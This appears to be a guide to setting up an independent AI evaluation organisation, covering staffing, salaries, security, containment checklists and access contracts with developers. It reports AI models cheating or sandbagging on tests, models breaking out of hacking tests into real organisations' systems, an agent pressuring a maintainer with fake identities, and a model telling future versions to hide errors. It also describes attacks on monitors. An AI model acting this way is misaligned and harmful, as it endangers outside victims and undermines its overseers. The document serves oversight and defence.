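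Applicants should be allowed to use AI tools, since they will use them on the job. The evaluator should therefore give the test to a current model before each hiring round. If the model scores 18, the test no longer distinguishes between applicants, and the evaluator needs subtler problems or a conversation in which applicants defend their decisions.

Applicants for an investigator role need a different exercise. They could receive a safety policy, a test log and an interview transcript that give different dates for the same safety test. A good applicant would list the possible innocent explanations, say which record would settle the matter and name the person to ask, without accusing the company of lying over one wrong date.

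### Competing with developers for staff

In a fundraising post for METR, Barnes argued that the organisation needs to pay high salaries. Developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex and increasingly depend on details of how the companies train their models and build safeguards. To judge these arguments, METR has to keep up with the latest safety research, so it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the developers. Its main constraint is finding excellent researchers and engineers, and because AI companies' pay has risen so sharply, the amount it raises limits how many it can recruit.

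The argument is convincing for people who assess a developer's technical claims, but less so when extended to every post, because editors and managers of human baselines usually have options other than a frontier lab.

The published salaries show how expensive this competition is. Most of those in the table come from the job advertisements described above. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* gives the range for researchers, and its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* gives the range for a security engineer. A job-board profile, *METR*, includes the organisation's lowest and highest advertised ranges. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists Apollo's research pay, and The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026) provides a comparison with other public research in Britain.

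| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR | IT systems engineer | $153,000–215,000 |
| METR | Research engineer or scientist | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Evaluation execution | $286,000–503,000 |
| METR | Application security engineer | $328,000–579,000 |
| METR | Chief information security officer | $492,000–578,000 |
| Transluce | Evaluation engineer | $310,000–500,000 |
| Transluce | Researcher, child safety and mental health | $250,000–500,000 |
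| Apollo Research | Research scientist, San Francisco | $204,000–385,000 |
| Apollo Research | Research scientist, London | £136,000–258,000 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations engineer, London (2025) | £100,000–200,000 |
| AISI | Red-team scientist or engineer | £65,000–145,000 |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Research engineer | £45,505–51,465 |

The $200,000 salary in the invented budget is close to the middle of Apollo's 2025 range in London, but below METR's range for researchers. Paying nine technical staff $350,000 each, the middle of METR's range, would add almost $1.7 million to the $4 million budget, including taxes and benefits. A founder who doesn't need to be near the developers' offices can save a lot by starting elsewhere.

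AISI's pay is also low next to Apollo's in London, even after a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the highest-paid level. But AISI pays far more than the Turing Institute because it adds a "technical allowance" to the normal civil service salary. It can also offer pre-release access to several frontier models and direct contact with government, which some researchers will value more than another £50,000.

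METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. The remaining gap in pay is mostly in shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. If a developer matched a salary of $350,000 and added shares worth $300,000 a year (an invented figure), METR's offer would be about 54% of the developer's. The shares could be worth much more for an employee who joined before a large rise in the company's valuation. METR also offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its research post, which suggests that even well-paid posts are hard to fill.

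People move between labs and evaluation organisations in both directions. METR's *Beth Barnes* records that she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist before her time at OpenAI, and AISI's technical staff include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Mikita Balesni, whom Apollo Research's *Member of Technical Staff* lists on its evaluation team, later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed him and two colleagues in October 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he and one of the others, Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

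These cases show that the same people suit both kinds of employer, but they don't show how often evaluators lose staff to developers. An evaluator can't prevent departures, so it should make sure two people understand every important test and every relationship with a developer.

Former lab staff are useful because they know where the evidence is. Someone who has trained models at a developer will know which logs exist, how a team might accidentally train against its own safety test, and when "we don't keep that data" is unlikely to be true. They can also tell which requests would take the developer an afternoon and which would take a month.

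Experience at an AI lab can also make former lab staff too forgiving. They may consider a practice acceptable because everyone at their old company did it, or hesitate to criticise a friend. They may also own shares in the company or hope to return to it, so the evaluation organisation needs rules on both. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from using some of what they know. The organisation should hire some former lab staff but avoid a team that comes mainly from one developer, and it should give at least one person from outside the industry enough authority to question what the others take for granted.

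### What AI agents do and what people still decide

AI agents now do much of the routine work. By late 2025, Apollo was using automation to build, run and analyse its evaluations. Its staff used language models to search transcripts for interesting evidence, and Apollo wanted its engineers to improve the automated workflows that scan results and draw preliminary conclusions. METR uses automated monitors, which it improved in early 2026, to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform in its tests.

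Suppose a campaign has 3,000 runs and a person needs 15 minutes to read each transcript. Reading them all would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 person-weeks. An 11-person team that starts a campaign every two weeks has only 22 person-weeks for each one. Suppose also that the model cheated in 60 runs, and that an automated monitor flags 54 of those and 147 in which it didn't cheat. People would then need about 50 hours to read the 201 flagged transcripts.

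However, the monitor missed six cases, which are among the 2,799 transcripts it cleared. If the team reads a random 200 of these transcripts, it will probably find none of the six. Such a sample can show that the monitor doesn't miss a large share of the cheating, but it is a poor way to find a rare, serious incident. To find one, the team should read the runs where cheating would matter most, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

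METR's findings from early 2026 are a useful guide to what else to delegate. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would behave. So an agent can rewrite an old test for new software, since the team can check that both versions give the same scores. It is less suited to deciding how a determined attacker would try to get around a safeguard.

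People also need to decide what counts as cheating, whether an employee's explanation is believable, and how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. An agent can suggest answers, but nobody can easily check whether they are right. Agents also made errors in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This division of work between people and agents applies to 2026 and may change quickly, so an evaluator should retest its own whenever it adopts a new model. Junior staff still need to do some of the routine reading, because they can't learn to recognise a strange transcript without having read ordinary ones.

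### How many assessments fifteen people can do

An assessment that takes six people four months uses 24 person-months. Fifteen assessors have 180 person-months a year. If 40% of that time goes to research, training and leave, 108 are left for assessments, which is enough for four a year with 12 person-months to spare.

Scheduling four assessments in a year is harder than this total suggests. A team of six can finish only three four-month assessments in a year, so the fourth has to overlap with one of them. During those four months, 12 of the 15 assessors would be busy with assessments, and most research and holidays would have to wait. If every assessment overran by a month, each would take 30 person-months and the organisation could finish only three. If four posts were empty for six months each, about 94 person-months would remain, which is also enough for only three.

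Permanent embedding takes more people. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems. If each person spent 60% of their time inside a developer, an evaluator would need ten staff to keep six there all year. Fifteen assessors could therefore cover one developer this way, but not two.

Six people can check a few of a lab's important claims thoroughly if they choose the claims before they start reading and state in the report what they left out, but they cannot check everything the company does. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents,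 and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

The developer's staff also have to contribute time, and an evaluator can't control when they are free. METR thanked employees at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their substantial effort on its joint assessment. An organisation with fifteen assessors should probably promise three assessments a year and agree to a fourth only after the first has finished on time.

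## Protecting confidential access and keeping tests contained

Even a small evaluator may hold login details for an unannounced model, notes on how the developer trained it, and test material that explains how to attack a network. It also runs agents that can act on other people's computers. It therefore needs far more security than most organisations of its size, both to keep attackers out and to keep its tests from affecting outside systems.

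### Why attackers target small evaluators

In March 2026, attackers stole METR's API key and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, three times the security item in the invented budget. A researcher with no access to sensitive material had put the key on a personal server. Because the developer had granted the credits for free, METR didn't pay for them, but there was also no spending limit to stop the thieves. Staff were slow to notice because their own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors.

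In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services, and internal access to sensitive data, while it investigated. Around the same time, an independent security researcher found a flaw that could have let outsiders read a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models but accidentally held some sensitive data. METR believes the attackers never found the flaw.

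METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. It divides its data into four categories: published material, access to public models, access to unreleased or unprotected models, and secrets such as training methods and release dates. It protects the last two most strictly. A small team can do the same to avoid slowing down work that needs little protection.

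A developer may also ask for a security certificate. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examined METR's evaluation platform. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor checks whether security controls are well designed on a particular date, while in a Type 2 examination the auditor also tests whether they work over several months. Neither would necessarily have caught the stolen key, which was on a server outside the platform.

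### METR's confidentiality policy

METR's confidentiality policy is mainly meant to stop staff from revealing confidential information in conversation or leaving it where others can see it. As of February 2026, METR described six levels of information, from public to "internally siloed", which is closed to most of its own staff. Facts about unreleased models are among the most restricted. Only the researchers on an evaluation may know what the model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. More staff can see METR's own methods, tasks and software, much of which it eventually publishes.

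At METR, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Researchers use the codename even with colleagues who know the real name, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only people on the evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. Labels on documents and chat channels show the confidentiality level, so nobody has to remember it.

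Staff also learn standard answers to sensitive questions. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, because anyone can check that. They should avoid saying that no company has a model that is close to a certain ability, since a listener could take this as information about models METR has seen. The organisation's policy also warns against confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model, because if staff said "no" whenever METR lacked access, "no comment" would reveal that it had access.

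New staff practise these answers in a one-to-one session with mock questions. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a project name in a calendar entry shown on a screen outside the meeting room, or a forecast on a public prediction market. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and praises people who handle secrets carefully, which is sensible because people who expect only blame will hide their mistakes.

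These rules slow the work down. If three evaluations are running at once, a researcher who fixes a scoring bug in the main code has to get the fix into three secret copies they may not know exist. The rules also make it harder to check each other's work. If six of METR's 25 technical staff are testing a model, the other 19 can't read its transcripts, even if one of them has seen the same odd behaviour elsewhere.

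An evaluator can reduce this second problem by giving each project one reviewer who has confidential access but doesn't run the tests. Other colleagues can check the same code on a public model, although that model may not produce the answers that the code scores incorrectly. A team of four probably can't maintain internal barriers at all, and should tell developers this before accepting their confidential information.

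### How tests reached real organisations in 2026

Irregular provided hacking tests to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected to the internet. Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations, and in the most serious case one reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

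Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident, in which Irregular inadvertently gave one of Meta's models internet access. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini reached three companies in May. Irregular told Sabin that the incident involved the same security issues as the other cases.

The UK's AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

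The parties' statements give this picture of who did what:

| Models | Who configured the test | Who noticed | Who told the outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular supplied the environment; Anthropic wrote the prompt | Anthropic, reviewing old runs on 23–24 July | Anthropic, from 27 July |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI says they know, but not who told them |
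| Meta's | Irregular | Irregular says it told the labs in late July | Irregular says it "ensured" they knew, but not who told them |
| Google's | Irregular | Irregular says it told the labs in late July | Google's security team |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at the UK institute | The institute | The institute's security team, on 28 July | The institute, partly through the software platform GitHub |

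Anthropic started its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the review found incidents that Anthropic and its evaluator had missed. That is a good reason to disclose even harmless incidents. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. Google confirmed its incidents publicly in September, after a newspaper report. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had thought the incidents didn't need public disclosure because they caused the affected companies no harm.

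Responsibility for the set-up is harder to assign. Anthropic says neither side knew the internet was available. Both could have checked every route to it beforehand, watched the tests live, or read more of the records afterwards. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on the testing procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company usually has 48–72 hours to complete a round of tests. An evaluator that accepts such deadlines should do as many checks as it can before the model arrives.

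Irregular also says that a fictional company in one test shared its name with a real web domain that Irregular's background check had missed. It proposes to check names again before each run, because someone may register a matching domain later. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this helps only if the domain is newer than the test, and Irregular didn't say whether it was. He also criticises Irregular for not giving dates or naming the people responsible for the corrections. The criticism seems fair. Irregular's claim that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents arose in a different fictional scenario.

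When the models saw signs that a target was real, Opus 4.7 continued, but a newer Anthropic model and Gemini eventually stopped. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 31 August the company also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An evaluator can't know how an unreleased model will behave, so containment has to work even if the model never stops by itself.

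### What a test of agents needs

Agents should run in an *isolated environment*, on machines that hold nothing valuable and can't reach the evaluator's own systems. AISI used such an environment, and no agent tried to break out of it. This isolation protects the evaluator, but protecting other people on the internet also requires *network limits*. Someone has to test these limits from inside the environment before every run, on each machine the agent can use, because a connection that is closed in the design document may still be open in practice.

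Evaluators disagree about whether to allow any internet access during tests. Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without it, since human attackers use the internet. AISI now requires testers to justify allowing access. For a small evaluator, it is usually safer to copy the necessary tools into the test environment beforehand. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, so the evaluation report should mention it.

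The evaluator also needs logs of every command and outside connection, stored where the agent can't change them. But reading logs later is a poor substitute for watching a test as it happens. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and the company didn't discover it until August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

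*Live monitoring* of hacking tests is difficult because a model doing exactly what the test asks also looks suspicious. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In Anthropic's first review, the three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, so someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Network traffic is much easier to monitor. In a test that is supposed to be offline, a single successful outside connection is enough to raise an alarm. Unusual data transfers also alerted AISI's security team, even though its test allowed internet access.

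A *stop procedure* lets staff end every run and isolate the machines quickly. AISI did this within about an hour of the alert. However, the unsanctioned actions had begun on Saturday 25 July, and the alert didn't come until the following Tuesday. AISI had relied on general security monitoring and is now adding monitoring that can block such actions during a test. A small team that can't watch a test overnight should set it to stop automatically on any unexpected connection, or run it only during working hours.

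Finally, a named person has to be responsible for each test and have the authority to stop it. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta who may approve a test with reduced safeguards and whether its staff had monitored one such test in real time (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Any evaluator should be able to say, before a test starts, who may approve it and whether staff will monitor it in real time.

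### Who checks, who pays and who tells the victims

After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked outside organisations to follow a set of best practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. A new evaluator should therefore expect such terms in its contracts and read them with its security staff as well as a lawyer.

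The contract should name one party to check the configuration and send the results to the other before the run. If the contract makes both parties responsible without saying who does what, each may assume the other has checked. The evaluator is usually the better choice when it runs the environment, but the developer may have written the prompt, so it should still confirm that the prompt matches the set-up.

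*Liability* is more difficult. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection laws, and that the affected organisations never consented to being targets. Suppose a model damages a stranger's website during a test and the owner loses $3 million. The owner could try to sue either the evaluator or the developer, because the contract between them doesn't bind the owner and can only settle how the two of them share the cost.

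A developer might ask the evaluator to indemnify it, which means covering any loss the developer suffers because of the test. If the evaluator in the invented budget agreed to this and had $1 million of insurance, a $3 million loss would use up all $2 million of its reserves. If the two split the loss equally, the evaluator would owe $1.5 million and lose only $500,000 of its reserves. A reasonable rule is for each party to pay for mistakes in what it controls, but it wouldn't settle a case like Anthropic's, in which the mistake was a misunderstanding. The contract should therefore also set a default split for shared mistakes and cap the evaluator's share at an amount it can insure.

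The founder should describe a typical test to the insurer and get a written answer on what the policy covers. Some policies deal mainly with attacks on the policyholder, and many exclude deliberate acts. An insurer might argue that launching a hacking agent with its safeguards off was deliberate, even though nobody meant the agent to leave the test.

A pause in testing could also reduce an evaluator's income. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". If a developer that pays $1.6 million a year paused testing for six weeks and stopped paying during that time, the evaluator would lose about $185,000, even if another organisation had caused the pause.

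The contract should also specify who will *notify the affected organisations*, and how soon. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, so until then they had no reason to change their passwords. A deadline of 24 hours seems reasonable for a first warning, even if the investigation has barely begun. If the developer misses that deadline, the evaluator should be free to warn the organisations without the developer's permission, regardless of the confidentiality terms. The contract should also cover notifying authorities, which Google did, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts, which may contain both the developer's secrets and the victim's data.

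### A checklist before each run

The person responsible should go through this list and not start the run until every item is complete.

1. Write down which systems the agent may touch and what it may not do, including contacting real people. Put both in its instructions.
2. Make sure the instructions are true, especially about internet access.
3. Have someone complete the task by the intended route. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
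4. Search for every fictional company, person, web address and software package on the day of the run, and rename any that match something real.
5. Try to reach the internet from every machine the agent can use. Any connection that isn't on the approved list means the run can't start.
6. Remove real passwords, keys and other clients' data from the environment, and set spending limits on accounts where possible.
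7. Get written approval, with reasons, for any internet access or reduced safeguards.
8. Trigger the alarm with a harmless connection and check that it appears in the logs.
9. Practise the stop procedure and record how long it takes.
10. Name the person on duty for every hour of the run, including nights and weekends, and give them contact details for the developer, the lawyer and the insurer.
11. Send the results to the other party and wait for its written confirmation.
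12. Repeat the checks if anyone changes the model, the instructions or the network.

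## Negotiating access and the right to publish

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge on 12 September, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence". An evaluator still needs a contract that specifies which records its staff can open, whom they can question and who approves the final text.

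The companies were less generous in the negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. A new organisation should therefore expect worse terms than METR gets.

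The law doesn't settle much of this, so most of the evaluator's rights will depend on what it negotiates. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They also write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

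### Five agreements compared

Reuters reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds *employee-level access*, which means access to models, documents and colleagues comparable to that of a developer's own researcher.

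METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Its six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

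OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

| Agreement | Task | Team and time | Main access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Internal tools and ordinary conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories; METR can criticise the redactions |
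| Apollo at OpenAI | Test four claims about models that might covertly subvert their developer's intentions | Six people for four months | Code, training data, checkpoints and reasoning traces | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Depends on agreed resources | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | One training run | Report after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
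| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI decides on any further access | Own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers | Publishes what it learns as the work progresses |

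The access arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If METR's staff at Anthropic notice a gap in the monitoring records, they can look through the internal tools and ask whoever maintains the monitor. An evaluator at OpenAI would first have to check whether the gap falls within the agreed scope and whether the right person is on the approved list.

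### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

On 13 November, Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents, and can bring some of their own tools. Transluce says this is not employee-level access.

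The six-week pilot is effectively shorter because it starts in early December and runs over Christmas and New Year, when many of the people who can answer questions may be away.

Transluce will not accept payment. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace, so Transluce's main cost is its staff. Four people on the technical salaries in the invented budget would cost about $115,000 for six weeks, including taxes and benefits. An established nonprofit can raise that from donors, but a new evaluator might spend much of its first grant on one unpaid pilot.

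OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are reasonable grounds, though a developer could stretch "confidentiality" to keep out a well-informed critic. An evaluator should ask for a written reason whenever the developer rejects someone, and for the right to publish how many people it rejected.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is perhaps the best term in the agreement, because it makes any refusal public. It is most useful when the evaluator's requests are specific. "OpenAI declined to show us the monitor's false-negative rate for October" gives readers far more information than "OpenAI declined some requests for data".

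Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost everything Transluce sees inside the company. Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models, which could make an accurate report misleading. For example, if one of OpenAI's tests caught 90 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model but only 40 of 100 from an internal one, Transluce could publish only the first result. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but they still wouldn't learn that the test works much worse on the kind of model OpenAI might release next.

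The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see both numbers, because Transluce will give it the complete findings. That is much better than reporting only to the executives, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on the findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it first goes to its contact there, and can then escalate the dispute to the executives and the committee or raise it with the committee directly. The published terms don't provide for an arbitrator outside OpenAI.

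Transluce will document its working conditions in its final report using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Documenting the conditions doesn't imply that all of them were met, so readers will need to check for any that were missing. A founder can also use the standard before signing a contract, by drafting the disclosure from the proposed terms and renegotiating any that the evaluator would be embarrassed to publish.

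(AEF-1 is separate from the Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, which also calls for protection from retaliation and had more than 200 signatories by October.)

Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a second assessment in early 2027. OpenAI expects it to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results affect release decisions, according to thezvi. Because the details aren't final, Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while writing the first report.

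### Apollo's four months and the attestation rule

Apollo will have nearly three times as long. It will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. Its first report will cover whether training gave models an incentive to do this. The second will cover whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

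Apollo will see relevant code, datasets, and the reasoning traces and rewards from training runs, and can prompt intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Checkpoint access matters because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator with only the finished model couldn't tell when such behaviour began or what the training was rewarding at the time.

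OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold or redact information simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's published terms don't include this promise. The promise is hard to enforce because the same training record can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

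Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An *attestation* is a developer's formal confirmation of a fact that an evaluator learned informally. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for four days, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it could publish the finding without an attestation. If it couldn't see the records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

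Such a rule makes sense because employees make mistakes. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought was wrong, and a formal process gives someone a reason to check. But a request for attestation also reveals to the company what an employee said, and it may be easy to guess which employee. An evaluator can protect its sources by asking broader questions. If Apollo asked OpenAI to attest to every interruption of the monitor over six months, OpenAI couldn't easily tell which one an employee had mentioned.

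### What METR proposed and what it obtained

In October, METR set out what a thorough alignment assessment would require. It envisioned a broad survey of misalignment and, according to Mother Jones, was looking for a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions. It had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

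At OpenAI, METR will instead look for misaligned behaviour only in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Critics who call the assignment extremely narrow are right that it covers only one run, but they slightly underrate how deeply METR can study that run. If METR finds that a model hides its mistakes, it can examine checkpoints to see when this began. But if the behaviour came from an earlier, smaller run, METR may not be able to trace it back. It also couldn't determine how often the same thing happens when OpenAI's staff use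 other models.

### Clauses about evidence

A weak *scope* clause lets the developer choose the part of its work where it expects no trouble. METR's assignment partly avoids this, because "the largest run" is a rule that doesn't depend on what OpenAI already knows about the results. A founder who can't get a broad scope should ask for a rule like this, such as covering the three models the company's staff use most.

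The clause on *models and checkpoints* should name the exact versions and require the developer to report any later changes. Otherwise the evaluator may test a model that nobody uses any more. To investigate an incident, the evaluator needs access to the models that were involved. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements for such investigations include being able to run all of these models and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

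If the contract mentions only "reasoning outputs", the lab can provide a summary instead of the model's raw reasoning. A summary might leave out reasoning about whether the task is a test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR raw chains of thought for its joint assessment in early 2026, so an evaluator can cite that precedent if one of them says such access is impossible.

If the developer picks which transcripts to share, the evaluator can't tell how typical they are. Even a random sample can be too small to reveal rare misbehaviour. If a certain kind of misbehaviour occurs in one run out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 transcripts has only about a 39% chance of including at least one case. The evaluator would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. A contract that promises "a representative sample" without giving a number could therefore make rare misbehaviour almost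 impossible to find.

Documents that already existed when the evaluator arrived are especially valuable, because their writers weren't trying to reassure an outsider. METR received some for its review of Anthropic's pilot report. An evaluator would miss earlier drafts and internal disagreements under a clause that provides only summaries written for the evaluator, or one that excludes the company's messaging system, where staff often mention problems before anyone writes a report.

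The usual weakness of an interview clause is that the developer chooses the interviewees. The managers it approves may know what the policy requires but not that a team has stopped following it. They may also answer more cautiously if someone from the legal department is present. The evaluator should ask to choose some of the interviewees and to speak to them in private.

The contract should state the compute allowance in tokens. If the evaluator wants to give each run 100 million tokens, the highest budget in the UK institute's network attack test, an allowance of 2 billion would cover only 20 runs. If the contract promises only "reasonable" compute, the evaluator might not discover the limit until halfway through testing. Weak results could then simply be due to too few tokens.

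The agreed access period should start when the accounts work and the data are complete. METR and Redwood Research originally had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. This grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete data.

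Developers may also want to observe the evaluators. When METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI had their researchers accompanied on site and kept the devices it issued on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an observer can see which suspicion the evaluator is pursuing and may discourage employees from talking. It would be better for the observer to stay outside during interviews.

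### Clauses about the report

A developer that gives up its veto over publication can get much of it back through the definition of confidential information. Reuters reported in The Indian Express that it had seen a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" means everything that isn't already public, the evaluator can publish its opinion but hardly any of the evidence for it. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the evaluator more protection because Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand.

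A developer can also delay a report until nobody uses the model it describes. METR and Redwood finished their attacks on OpenAI's monitors on 11 August and published on 22 October, 72 days later. Some delay was probably useful, since it gave OpenAI time to fix vulnerabilities before others read about them. But a contract should set a deadline for the developer's comments, perhaps 14 days, after which the evaluator can publish. For a dangerous vulnerability, the contract could set a longer deadline and give the evaluator the right to check the fix. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

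Redaction is less harmful when readers know about it. In the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI now says it normally lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic goes further and lets METR say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided METR doesn't reveal the redacted content.

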